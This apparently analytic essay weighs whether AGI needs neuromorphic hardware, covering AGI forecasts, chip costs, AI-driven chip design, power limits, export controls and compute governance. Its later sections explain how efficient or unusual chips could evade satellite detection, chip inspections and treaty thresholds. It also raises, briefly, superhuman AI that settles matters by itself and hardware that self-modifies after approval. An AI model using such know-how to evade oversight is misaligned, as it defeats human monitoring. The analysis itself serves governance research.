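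Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI could greatly accelerate AI research with a fixed amount of computing power. Erdil's forecast has also moved earlier. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025, Erdil thought it would take about 30 years to automate everything people can do remotely.

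| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone | Method | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI researchers preferable to the best human team without AI | model and judgement | 2027 |
| Hassabis | 2026 | human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | judgement | 2028–2029 |
| Patel | November 2026 | as good as the best experts in every field | judgement | by 2030 |
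| Goodheart Labs | May 2026 | AGI, as three platforms define it | combined platforms | median 2031 |
| METR | February 2026 | 99% of AI research and development automated | model | about 2032 |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | four conditions, including robotics | platform | median 2033 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | full automation | judgement | median 2040 |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | better than top professionals, at up to 5× the cost | survey | 2047, if before 2100 |
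| Experts | April–May 2026 | same as above | survey | 2050, if before 2100 |

Recent experience is a reason to give the survey dates less weight. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters had underestimated it most, experts had also underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic. In the survey itself, for example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long it takes a human expert. The median forecasts of all three groups were between three and four hours, and a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Still, people can underestimate progress on such tests and be right that automating whole jobs will take decades.

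### The hardware behind the dates

The forecasts that explain their reasoning start from AI running on conventional accelerators. The AI Futures Project tracks "effective compute", which combines the computing power used for training with how efficiently the software uses it. Its model leaves out the automation of hardware research, though two of the forecasters manually adjust their forecasts for it after the Automated Coder milestone. Patel and Erdil argue mostly about software. The surveys and platforms don't specify hardware, so a few participants may have had brain-like chips in mind.

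None of these forecasts includes a separate probability for a change of hardware. That omission is some evidence that AGI doesn't need neuromorphic hardware, because people who expect AGI by 2030 evidently think existing kinds of chip will be enough. It is weaker evidence for the later dates, because someone who expects AGI in 2050 might think it has to wait for better hardware, and the published medians wouldn't show that.

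### Does AGI have to be as efficient as a brain?

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AGI, argued in an online exchange that a computer could be about 10,000 times less energy-efficient than a 20-watt human brain before its electricity cost as much as the local minimum wage. The sum is easy to check:

20 W × 10,000 = 200 kW

200 kW × $0.10 per kWh = $20 an hour

So the figure is right for a wage of $20, but at $10 it would be 5,000. Byrnes makes a similar point about space. An AI worker that filled a server rack might take up 1,000 times as much room as a brain, but probably still less than a person in a cubicle.

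Electricity is only a small part of the cost of computing, so the real margin is narrower. Epoch AI's model data centre costs $8.5 billion a year for a gigawatt of computing equipment, or about 97 cents an hour per kilowatt. At that rate, 200 kilowatts costs about $194 an hour, and $20 an hour pays for only 21 kilowatts, roughly 1,000 times the power of a brain. Under the survey's definition of AGI, if the equivalent human labour costs $50 an hour, the AI can cost up to $250 an hour, which pays for nearly 13,000 times the power of a brain.

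Conventional chips may not need anything like that margin. Ostrovsky estimates that a chatbot's reply uses 0.6 watt-hours, enough to power a brain for 1.8 minutes, about as long as many people take to type 100 words. The energy use is therefore already similar for short pieces of writing. This doesn't make a GPU as efficient as a brain, which also handles sight, movement and learning while its owner types, and a long job for an AI agent takes far more energy than one reply.

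One reader replied to Byrnes that near-human efficiency in power and space would need "something like neuromorphic hardware". The reader was thinking of robots with human-level intelligence and a brain-sized computer, for which a 200-kilowatt machine would be no use. But the reader agreed that AGI doesn't require such hardware and would probably run first on ordinary machines. A small server farm could control a robot remotely. On this view, brain-like hardware would matter later, for making AGI cheap and portable.

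Byrnes also questioned whether spikes are a good way to run the brain's algorithms. Evolution had only neurons to work with, so it may have had to fit the algorithms to unsuitable hardware. A fast serial processor can imitate many slow parallel ones, but not vice versa, so the brain may lack shortcuts that a digital chip could use.

Byrnes gave a probability of under 10% that the first dedicated chip able to run a human-level AGI algorithm will use spikes, but wasn't comfortable going below 1% and said the estimate was "not really based on much". The estimate leaves out analog in-memory chips that don't spike. It also covers only the first chip made specially for the algorithm, which could well appear after AGI has already run on GPUs. On Byrnes's reasoning, the probability that AGI will need neuromorphic hardware would be lower.

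### What conventional chips have done so far

AI can already do some work at the level of the best people while running on conventional chips rather than brain-like hardware, though it may still fall short of AGI. Patel says models went from barely solving any problems in a high-school mathematics competition in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours in 2026. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

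The same systems are still poor at much ordinary work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says that AI is worse than humans at almost everything, and that a model that can solve a Millennium Prize problem can't do a video editor's job. Patel has long argued that models are less productive because they lack basic abilities to learn. A person gets better at a job over months of doing it. If AGI needs that ability, the question is whether GPUs can provide it at a reasonable cost.

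### What would weaken the premise

Suppose AGI needed 100 trillion weights, one for each synapse in the brain-scale system that IBM aimed to build under SyNAPSE. At one byte each, the weights would fill the memory of 1,250 H100s. With servers and networking, that is about 1.5 megawatts of computing equipment, which would cost roughly $1,500 an hour at Epoch AI's rate. If 64 copies of the AI shared the weights, as chatbot users do now, each copy would cost about $23 an hour.

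Copies can share GPUs only if they have the same weights. If each copy had to keep changing all its weights to learn, as a brain changes its synapses, it would need its own 1,250 GPUs and cost the full $1,500 an hour. That is more than most human labour costs and six times the $250 limit in the example above. **An algorithm like this would be the best reason to think that AGI needs different hardware**, but it isn't clear that AGI requires one. Copies could share most of their weights and each keep a small separate set, or store what they learn as text.

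Today's neuromorphic machines wouldn't solve the problem either. The roughly 780 Hala Points needed for that many synapses could draw up to 2 megawatts, more than the H100s. A chip would have to store weights much more densely and change them using little energy, which memristors might eventually do.

Another possible sign is a long stall in conventional AI. In August, the AI Futures Project put the growth of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, at 15 points a year. If scores stayed flat for several years while companies kept adding GPUs, it would be harder to believe that conventional chips were enough for AGI.

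A stall in AI progress could have causes other than hardware, such as a shortage of good training data or a missing idea about how to learn from experience. Researchers would probably test new ideas on GPUs first, and they have plenty of computing power to do so. By one rough estimate, a human lifetime involves about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, which would cost around $200,000 to run on conventional chips. Such estimates vary by several factors of ten, but a large AI company could afford that much computation even at 1,000 times the price. A stall would therefore count in favour of neuromorphic hardware mainly if researchers found an algorithm that clearly worked better at small scale but couldn't run it efficiently on GPUs at a larger scale.

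## Could AI research, power shortages or export controls bring it forward?

Gargini's rule implies that analog in-memory chips will arrive in about 2033, and Intel's chief executive is planning for a possibly brain-like architecture between 2036 and 2041. Several AGI forecasts are earlier than both dates. But those hardware estimates draw on decades when people did all the research, and AI now does some of the work of designing chips. Data centres are also running short of power, investors are funding alternatives to GPUs, and the United States limits which chips China can buy. Any of these changes could bring neuromorphic hardware forward, but all of them also help conventional chips, in some cases more.

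### AI that designs chips

Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) say in *Design Conductor 2.0* that taking a new advanced chip to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, costs more than $400 million and occupies hundreds of people for 18 to 36 months. Their AI agents designed a small accelerator in 80 hours, starting from a research paper on compressing a language model's working data. The agents laid it out for an FPGA, a chip that users can reconfigure after manufacture, so the design never went to a factory. The only test with a complete language model used just 64 tokens of text because the team lacked simulation servers.

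*ChipOmni* (2026) describes an agent that got closer to manufacture. It designed a small processor with memory and input-output circuits from a plain-language specification, with no further human help. The layout has 224,181 logic cells and passed its physical checks. Its area is 5.42 square millimetres, compared with 814 for an H100.

AI has also helped design full-sized accelerators. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that it and Broadcom had taken Jalapeño, a chip for running language models, from initial design to tape-out in nine months, partly by using OpenAI's own models. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from the first hiring, which is still very fast. Burt (2026) reports in *Nvidia Accelerates Chip Engineering With AI Agents* that Nvidia is also turning to AI, and that Cadence and Synopsys, which make chip-design software, are building agents into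 their tools.

Chip manufacturing hasn't sped up as much as chip design. Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, gave a rough timetable in an October 2026 interview, which Dong Jing reported in *“芯片大佬”Pat Gelsinger*. With AI tools, a good team can do the logic design of an accelerator in three months. It then waits at least three months for wafers and three more for packaging, and still has to fit the chip into a rack, so the chip isn't usable until nine months after the design is done. On these figures, even instant design by an AI would only cut the total from 12 months to nine.

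Nine months may also be optimistic. Jalapeño reached tape-out in November 2025, but OpenAI plans the first deployments for the end of 2026, and Shan and colleagues expect most of the output around the end of 2027.

New materials make the wait longer because engineers have to repeat fabrication many times. Suppose a new analog memory cell needs 12 rounds (an invented number), each depending on the results of the last. At three months a round, that takes three years, however quickly an AI analyzes the results. AI could still help a lot by choosing better experiments, so that six rounds are enough, or by simulating materials first and discarding the bad ones. But simulation can't show how many chips per wafer will work on a real production line, and AI can't skip reliability tests. Engineers heat chips to make them age faster, but a standard test still takes about 1,000 hours.

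Nanowire networks might gain more from AI than their immaturity suggests. They don't need a chip factory, so an automated laboratory could make and test many networks in the time it takes to get one wafer back from a factory. An AI researcher would need quick, cheap experiments like these to work out how to control the junctions.

Analog design is harder for AI than digital design. Gelsinger said AI still can't do much of the analog work, because engineers need a lot of data from real silicon to get it right. *Multi-Agent AI Design of a Nanowatt Biomedical Low-Pass Filter* (2026) is a partial counterexample. One agent reads papers and turns each into a testable hypothesis about the circuit, others simulate the candidates, and others draw and review the layout. All of them run on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But a filter is a small, familiar circuit. A crossbar is harder to simulate reliably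 because it has millions of cells that drift and vary, and their physics is less familiar.

AI may do most to bring neuromorphic hardware forward by writing software for it. Abreu and colleagues had to write low-level code for individual neurons to get a language model onto Loihi 2, and few companies would pay people to do that for every new model. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the company's coding agent helped engineers get three models that weren't in the original plan running well on Jalapeño within two months. For selected parts of one model, the AI's code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than code by human experts. If AI can write good code for a chip that had no software, the lock-in that protects GPUs weakens, and a newcomer can win with a smaller advantage over them.

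The new chip that has benefited so far, OpenAI's Jalapeño, is conventional rather than neuromorphic. It multiplies matrices in a systolic array and keeps its weights in stacks of HBM. OpenAI also designed it to behave predictably so that AI could program it easily, which is much harder with an analog chip whose weights drift.

AI might also find better algorithms for spiking chips. Katti and colleagues cite work by Izhikevich (2025) that imitates transformers with spikes and look-up tables, using 10,000 times fewer computational resources. If a result like that held up in a large, capable model, it could matter more than years of work on devices. But an AI looking for algorithms would test them on its owner's hardware, which means GPUs, so the research would be faster but still subject to the hardware lottery.

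*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) analyses three feedback loops in which AI improves the things it depends on. A loop sustains acceleration if doubling the research effort more than doubles the result, so that each advance takes less time than the one before.

| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone sustains acceleration | Room for growth |
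|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | algorithms and data | about 3 months to train a new model | about 50% | 10 trillion times |
| Chip technology | quality of chips | many months to bring new technology into factories and make a stock of chips | about 65% | 1 million times |
| Chip production | number of chips | years to build factories | about 80% | 100,000 times |

The last column gives estimates of how far each loop could raise effective computing power before reaching physical limits, excluding any gains from space-based solar power. The probabilities don't account for human obstacles such as regulation. Past progress in chips supports the middle row because each doubling of spending on hardware research has yielded roughly five doublings of computation per dollar, though nearly all of that progress was in conventional chips.

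A millionfold improvement in chip technology would be hard to get from conventional chips alone. Katti and colleagues' estimate of the minimum energy for CMOS implies that an H100's 16-bit operations could become only about seven times more energy-efficient. Unless the extra computation used vastly more electricity, most of the gain would have to come from other changes, such as lower precision, less data movement or new devices. This is a good reason to expect a very capable AI to work on developing brain-like hardware eventually.

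AI-driven research probably wouldn't start with neuromorphic hardware. Davidson and colleagues expect a developer in a hurry to work first on software, then on chip designs that existing factories can make, because these bring the fastest gains. Digital spiking chips would fall into the second group. Memristors would mostly have to wait until factories could handle the materials, and by then AI improving its own software might already have produced AGI. Chip research is also harder to automate than software research, because much of the knowledge passes from expert to apprentice outside the AI companies and the experiments are physical.

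### Scarce electricity

An operator that can't get more power has a strong reason to pay for chips that do more with each megawatt. Shan and colleagues write that OpenAI is in this position, limited by data-centre power rather than by budget or floor space.

The pressure comes from AI's demand for electricity growing faster than the supply. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the chips become 26 to 40% more efficient each year, each year's chips need 1.8 to 2 times as much electricity as the previous year's. Dong reports Gelsinger's estimate that American energy capacity, after barely growing for 15 years, is growing by only about 4% a year. Because AI started from a small share of the total, its demand can grow faster than the supply for a short time.

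Katti and colleagues cite an industry estimate that moving data will use 10<sup>20</sup> joules a year worldwide by around 2035. That is about 3.2 terawatts, equivalent to some 3,200 one-gigawatt data centres running continuously. Nobody is going to build that much capacity in nine years, so the estimate is better evidence that growth in energy use must slow than that demand will reach that level.

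New grid connections take longer to arrange than GPU deliveries, so many operators install gas turbines and other generators on site. xAI's Colossus 2 relies heavily on its own generators because its grid connection is far behind. Epoch AI estimated the site's computing equipment at 946 megawatts in September 2026. Local opposition could add to the delays. On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted.

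For the largest American operators, getting power soon is probably harder than getting chips. Nvidia also describes data centres as power-limited, although it has an interest in saying so because its newest chips are its most efficient. Gelsinger expects some projects to default because their owners bought GPUs that they couldn't power. Chips aren't plentiful either. In *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (Axios, 2026), Richard Ho, who runs OpenAI's hardware programme, says the company will need its own chips as well as Nvidia's and AMD's. OpenAI's Jalapeño chip isn't designed for training, so it can't replace the GPUs that the company uses to make new models.

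A power shortage doesn't necessarily help neuromorphic chips, because operators can pay more for power. If electricity is about 7% of a data centre's total cost, tripling its price raises that total by only about 14%. Few operators would switch to an unfamiliar chip to avoid that. A shortage matters when operators can't get more power quickly at any reasonable price, and it has to last until the new chips are ready. If a company starts designing a chip for the 2026 shortage and ships it in 2031, new gas turbines may already have ended the shortage.

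Designers of conventional chips are also responding to the shortage. OpenAI measured 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt on the Jalapeño chip as on Nvidia's Blackwell systems. Shan and colleagues, who watched the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, think Nvidia's newer Rubin would be a fairer comparison, but they found Jalapeño ahead of the published Rubin results too. Neither comparison includes the long, many-step sessions that AI agents produce.

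OpenAI's figures make an awkward comparison for Loihi 2. On Kimi K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters, Jalapeño processed 18,195 tokens a second per kilowatt of rated chip power, counting prompts and answers together. That is about 55 millijoules per token. The test used roughly eight prompt tokens for every answer token. With the same mix, the estimates by Abreu and colleagues put Loihi 2 at

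(8 × 3.7 + 405) ÷ 9 ≈ 48 millijoules per token

for a model with 370 million parameters. So the conventional chip uses about as much energy per token on a model 2,700 times larger. The comparison is hard on Loihi 2, which is a 2021 design and was serving one user instead of many, and Kimi uses only a fraction of its weights for each token. But an operator short of power would be choosing between the chips as they are.

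### Money

Unconventional AI, Naveen Rao's start-up, has raised $475 million to build chips that use 1,000 times less energy than current ones by letting many simple elements interact until they settle on a result. In *Unconventional AI buys Israeli chip startup NeuReality to speed product development* (Nellis, 2026), Rao says the company expected to spend three years on research and to need five for a product. With AI tools, it had made its first test chip within a year of the funding and nearly finished a second, so it bought NeuReality, whose engineers have experience finishing products. *בכ-200 מיליון דולר* (Gilad, 2026), in the Israeli newspaper Globes, reports a price of about $200 million.

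Five years from the December 2025 funding round would be the end of 2030, so a company running ahead of plan might have a product in 2028 or 2029, much sooner than Gargini's rule suggests. This is plausible partly because the design may not need new materials. Chipmakers already mass-produce oscillators, the components Unconventional AI wants to compute with, as Deutscher (2026) explains in *Unconventional AI debuts oscillator-based Un-0 model series*.

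Still, the company's work is at an early stage. Its Un-0 models, trained on datasets of tiny images, generate images with at most 16,384 oscillators, which exist only in simulation. A test chip made in less than a year is good evidence of fast design but not of a thousandfold saving, and Rao gave Reuters no measurements.

Rain AI promised even more. Its processor was supposed to train models with 10,000 times the energy efficiency of GPUs and could have reached customers in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI to buy neuromorphic AI chips for $51 million*. OpenAI's $51 million order was a non-binding letter of intent that depended on a successful pilot. After its main funding round collapsed, Rain sought a $3 million loan to keep operating, according to AIM Research's *Rain AI’s Neuromorphic Vision Hits Financial Hurdles*. It then failed to find a buyer, and almost all its employees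 left. OpenAI bought some of the patents but never any chips, according to The Information's *OpenAI Acquired Patents from Altman-Backed AI Chip Startup*.

Investors have kept funding alternatives since then. Bloomberg's *Bill Gates’ Fund Leads $110 Million Funding in Chip Upstart* (2026) reports the latest round for Neurophos, which aims to outperform today's AI accelerators with a new technology. The energy shortage is one reason for investors' interest. Lightspeed's *Investing In Unconventional AI* (2025) cites projections that energy supply will constrain computing within three to four years.

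The two start-ups' rounds total $585 million. Nvidia's data-centre business took in that much in under two days in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Revenue isn't research spending, but the start-ups' funding is also small compared with the cost of developing a chip. Krishna and colleagues put that cost at $400 million for an advanced chip, so Unconventional AI's funding would pay for one attempt by the usual methods. AI should make design cheaper, but it doesn't reduce the price of masks, the templates for printing a chip. A set costs more than $30 million for the newest processes.

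Money from the conventional industry might also help indirectly. Gelsinger, who says HBM stores too little in too much space and runs hot, has invested in a start-up working on a replacement. He favours ferroelectric materials, which hold data in the direction of their internal electric polarisation. Katti and colleagues list them among the candidates for artificial synapses. If memory makers learned to mass-produce these materials for ordinary data centres, designers of analog chips would be spared some of the slowest and most expensive work.

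They wouldn't inherit all of it, because commercial versions of these new memories mostly store one bit per cell. A denser, cooler memory beside the GPU would also ease the data-movement problem that makes people want in-memory computing. Gelsinger, who counts nearly 100 competing AI inference chips, expects the market to settle on a few platforms because building at scale takes tens of billions of dollars. A neuromorphic platform could be one of them, but its maker would have to persuade a large AI company to commit to it early.

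### Export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. It has changed the rules several times, and in December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies therefore have a reason to look for designs that don't need the newest factories. The memory restriction also gives them a reason to consider in-memory computing in particular, because it doesn't need separate memory stacks.

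Some neuromorphic hardware fits this need well. Peking University's phase-change chip uses a 40-nanometre process and IBM's HERMES a 14-nanometre one, while the H100 needs a 5-nanometre one. Analog circuits gain little from smaller transistors, so they lose less by being made in older factories. Digital spiking chips fit less well. They are already short of room for the SRAM that stores their weights, and SRAM takes up even more room on an older process.

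China has active neuromorphic research, including the Darwin Monkey machine and the SpikingBrain models. It is harder to show that export controls are the cause, since European and American laboratories pursue similar ideas without them. The more obvious response to the controls is to make conventional chips domestically, accept that each is slower than Nvidia's best, and use more of them. SpikingBrain illustrates this, since its developers ran their brain-inspired software on MetaX's conventional accelerators.

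China can tolerate less efficient chips partly because it has been adding generating capacity much faster than the United States. If electricity were 7% of total cost, chips that used three times as much of it for the same work would raise that cost by about 14%, and the extra chips needed would add more. So although China has the strongest reason to avoid advanced factories, it has a weaker reason to save energy. Its government might still fund memristors if it treated them as a strategic project, and it could keep paying after private investors would have given up.

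Export controls are most likely to produce useful brain-like hardware before AGI if AGI depends on a slow build-up of industry. Davidson and colleagues think an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would most likely happen first in the United States, where the owners of AI algorithms and chips would hold most of the power. If progress also required robots to build factories, they think China's industrial base and looser regulation would make it more likely to play a large part.

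### Why the dates depend on each other

Fast AI progress brings AGI nearer and may also speed up the hardware. That might sound like good news for neuromorphic chips, but it can make them less likely to arrive first. Take the earlier invented example, in which someone expects AGI around 2032, give or take four years, and competitive hardware around 2037, give or take five. If *ρ* is the correlation between the two dates, the chance that the hardware comes first is

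Φ(−5 ÷ √(4² + 5² − 2*ρ* × 4 × 5))

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. With no correlation, this is the 22% from before. With a correlation of 0.5 it falls to about 14%. When both dates tend to move together, an early surprise in the hardware usually comes with an early AGI, and the hardware stays behind.

A power shortage could have the opposite effect. It would slow the training of larger models and raise the price that operators would pay for efficient chips, so later AGI would tend to go with earlier hardware. With a correlation of −0.5 between the two dates, the chance that the hardware comes first rises to about 26%.

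Manufacturing delays make the dependence stronger for early AGI dates. Even Jalapeño, a conventional chip with a guaranteed buyer, will need about two years to get from tape-out to most of its planned output. If AGI arrives in 2028, a neuromorphic chip on the same schedule would have to be at tape-out now, and help from a nearly human-level AI in 2027 would come too late. An AGI date of 2045 would leave time for Gargini's full 15 years from laboratory to market, even without much help from AI. Anyone forecasting when neuromorphic hardware will be competitive therefore has to state which AGI date they are assuming.

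## Could it matter even if it arrives after AGI?

Neuromorphic hardware that arrives after the first AGI can't make that AGI possible or change its date, almost by definition. It could still affect how many AI systems run afterwards, where they run and what they cost, or whether people can understand and govern them. Companies will still buy chips after the first AGI exists, and governments will still try to regulate them, so arriving late matters much less for these effects.

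"After AGI" is also a vague date. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that does research better than the best human team in 2027, while Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040. By these forecasts, a chip that went on sale in 2035 would arrive after the first milestone but before the second.

The best argument for premise 4 (that late hardware can't change what matters) is that events after AGI could move very fast. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, warn that AI able to do AI research could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. Whoever controlled such a system, or the system itself, might then settle the important questions before anyone could bring a new material into a chip factory. But Davidson and colleagues give only about a 50% chance that software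 improvements alone would sustain that acceleration. Governments might also stop it. Scher and colleagues propose a halt that could last decades, long enough for even the slow hardware in the earlier table to mature.

### How many copies could run?

Suppose a data centre has 100 megawatts of power. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how to enforce AI treaties, use a round figure of 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s, so the site could hold 100,000. (Epoch AI's multipliers for servers, networking and cooling would cut that by about 40%, but wouldn't change the ratios below.)

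Suppose also that the AI has a trillion weights of one byte each. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory between them, enough for the weights and about 4.4 gigabytes of working data for each of 64 copies. Memory speed would limit each copy to about 40 tokens a second. The site then runs

100,000 ÷ 16 × 64 = 400,000 copies

A tenfold gain in energy efficiency could mean several things:

| What uses a tenth of the energy for the same work | Copies at 100 MW |
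|---|---|
| nothing | 400,000 |
| the accelerators | about 630,000 |
| the accelerators, with cooling and electrical losses shrinking in proportion | about 830,000 |
| everything on the site | 4 million |

Copies work around the clock, so 400,000 of them work as many hours a week as 1.7 million full-time employees, and 4 million work as many as 17 million. These figures don't account for the quality of their work.

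If the new chips cost as much per unit of work as the old ones, each copy would be only about 6% cheaper, since electricity is about 7% of total cost. To run 4 million copies, the owner would still have to buy ten times as much hardware.

It is uncertain whether there would be demand for the extra copies. Sevilla, in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, which suggests that operators would use the saving to run more AI. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, are less sure. They estimate that the hardware produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's best models, or about 1.9 billion on a cheaper one. If a fifth of that computing power earned money at current prices, the main estimate would imply revenue of $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year, but the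 leading developers would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if their revenue kept growing fivefold annually. Li and Bye therefore think a glut is possible, in which case operators would have little reason to hurry to buy a new kind of chip.

Conventional chips will also multiply the number of copies. If their efficiency improves by 26 to 40% a year, a tenfold gain takes seven to ten years. But the supply of computing grows much faster. At the 2.5-fold yearly growth in new computing power that Juniewicz and You estimate, a tenfold increase takes two and a half years. At the 4.6-fold growth that Li found in the capacity to run agents, it takes 18 months. So if the world can keep building power plants and data centres, a tenfold efficiency gain from neuromorphic hardware would make a given number of copies possible perhaps two years sooner. If the electricity supply stops growing,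 efficiency becomes almost the only way to add copies, and the same gain could matter for much longer.

Neuromorphic hardware could also change where AI runs. The 400,000 copies that used 100 megawatts could run at a 10-megawatt site. If the chips used little enough power, a robot or sensor could run a capable model without a connection to a data centre. That would help protect the owner's privacy, but it would also make it harder to monitor what AI is doing.

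### Could governments still keep track of it?

Most proposals for controlling dangerous AI rely on controlling the chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains why this could work. Large clusters of AI chips use a lot of power and are hard to hide. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, which nobody can do with a published algorithm. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, and only a few companies can make the best ones. Owners of neuromorphic hardware could still keep others from using it, but the hardware could be easier to hide, harder to count and measure, and made by more companies.

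More efficient hardware would first make data centres easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, because the cooling equipment looks out of place on a building of that size. A 1-megawatt site needs only the kind of chillers that hospitals and supermarkets have on their roofs. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all those below. If hardware became ten times more efficient, a cluster equivalent to 10,000 H100s would draw 1 megawatt and look much like a supermarket from above. There would also be more places to search. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

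Any efficient chip causes this problem, whether or not it resembles a brain, and so do better algorithms. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, so a tenfold hardware gain equals about two more years of that trend. Their draft treaty would restrict research on more efficient AI chips for this reason, presumably including much neuromorphic research. It would also allow restrictions on brain-inspired AI if that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

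A problem more specific to neuromorphic hardware is that inspectors might not recognise the chips. Scher and colleagues say inspectors could identify today's AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and matrix-multiplying circuits, among other features. IBM's NorthPole stores a model's weights on the chip and has no high-bandwidth memory, so an inspector who relied on that memory as a sign would miss a NorthPole system that already runs an 8-billion-parameter model.

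The treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites, so somebody would have to decide how many spiking chips equal an H100. Intel's Hala Point counts as about five H100s by peak throughput, so a laboratory could legally run three of them without monitoring. That would be harmless today but might not be if spiking machines improve.

Officials would also have many more factories to watch if they had to track analog chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think officials could track new AI chips because TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes EUV machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that fewer than two dozen factories could make chips below 14 nanometres as of 2023. But the analog chips from IBM and Peking University use 14- and 40-nanometre processes and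 store their weights on the chip, so their makers need neither EUV machines nor high-bandwidth memory.

Researchers who study governing AI through chips have mostly put off this problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* doesn't systematically address neuromorphic, quantum or optical hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* covers neuromorphic chips in a footnote, describing them as mainly useful for inference and probably still dependent on the silicon supply chain in the short term. That description is right for existing chips, and it means that limits on training would still work for now. Under the EU's AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and developers do nearly all that training on GPUs, whatever chip runs the model later.

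Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, are more alarmed. They argue that limits based on operations don't fit neuromorphic chips, which compute in spikes and so could escape regulation altogether. Their main evidence is that NorthPole generated about 73 times as many tokens per joule as an H100. But NorthPole doesn't spike, and it was serving a batch of 28 while the H100 served one user. If the H100 could have served 28 without slowing down or drawing more power, NorthPole would have generated only about 2.6 times as many tokens per joule.

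Their argument about units is stronger. At Rager and Webster's rate of 10 ordinary operations per synaptic operation, the EU threshold would be 10<sup>24</sup> synaptic operations, but for a task with a rate of 1, it would be 10<sup>25</sup>. A developer training on spiking hardware would have an incentive to argue for the higher threshold.

As a replacement, Kashif and colleagues suggest that regulators require chip makers to publish the energy each chip uses per answer. That would help buyers but would be a poor measure of danger, because a chip that does the same harmful thing with less energy is, if anything, harder to control.

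*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) is more optimistic. It argues that efficiency gains also help whoever has the most computing power, so governing the frontier as it moves is probably enough. This holds only if the danger comes from being ahead, because an absolute ability, such as designing a pathogen, stays dangerous after the frontier has moved on. The argument also assumes that the companies at the frontier adopt the new hardware. A country cut off from GPUs might adopt it first, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that more controls on chips would strengthen rivals' incentive to build a separate computing industry.

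### Rager and Webster's safety concerns

Governments would also need to know what an AI running on such hardware was doing. Rager and Webster worried that governments might not be able to find out, that the hardware might change itself, and that anyone might be able to make it.

Interpretability research tries to work out why a model behaves as it does from its weights and internal activity. On a GPU, a researcher can read every number in the model, change one, and run it again. In a nanowire network, researchers mostly measure signals at the electrodes, and they can't repeat an experiment on an identical device because no two are identical. In 2023, Rager and Webster knew of no interpretability research on spike-based computing, so the claim that neuromorphic hardware would be harder to interpret was a reasonable inference rather than an experimental finding.

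They considered the objection that ordinary computers could simulate the hardware, so existing safety research would still apply. They answered that simulating physical systems at scale is often infeasible, and that even a perfect simulation would need new interpretability methods. Their answer seems right for nanowires. The objection mostly holds for digital chips, because developers train the model on GPUs first and can study it there. Analog chips fall in between, because the model on the chip is a noisy, drifting copy of the one on the GPU.

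Kashif and colleagues now argue more broadly that testing a system's answers, inspecting its weights and reviewing its training records all work badly on neuromorphic hardware. They propose studying it as physicists study other changing systems, by looking for the stable patterns it settles into and for spikes that synchronise. They don't report trying this on a chip, so the concern is still supported more by argument than by experiment.

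**Plasticity** is a network's ability to change with experience. In nanowires, a voltage can change how well a junction conducts, or it can break a single wire, after which metal ions may drift across the gap and reconnect it. Experimenters had shown both kinds of change by 2020. Rager and Webster feared that a device with long-term memory could use such changes to reorganise itself in ways nobody had planned. But they listed plasticity as "under development", and one of their counterarguments was that adaptive plasticity "is not supported by experimental results yet".

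Little has changed for nanowires, because their junctions still lose stored information within seconds. But Loihi, a digital spiking chip, has supported on-chip learning since 2018, and Kashif and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Renner and colleagues that ran backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, on spiking hardware. So there is now good evidence that a neuromorphic chip can change its own weights after an inspector has approved it, but still no evidence of one that reorganises itself into something much more capable.

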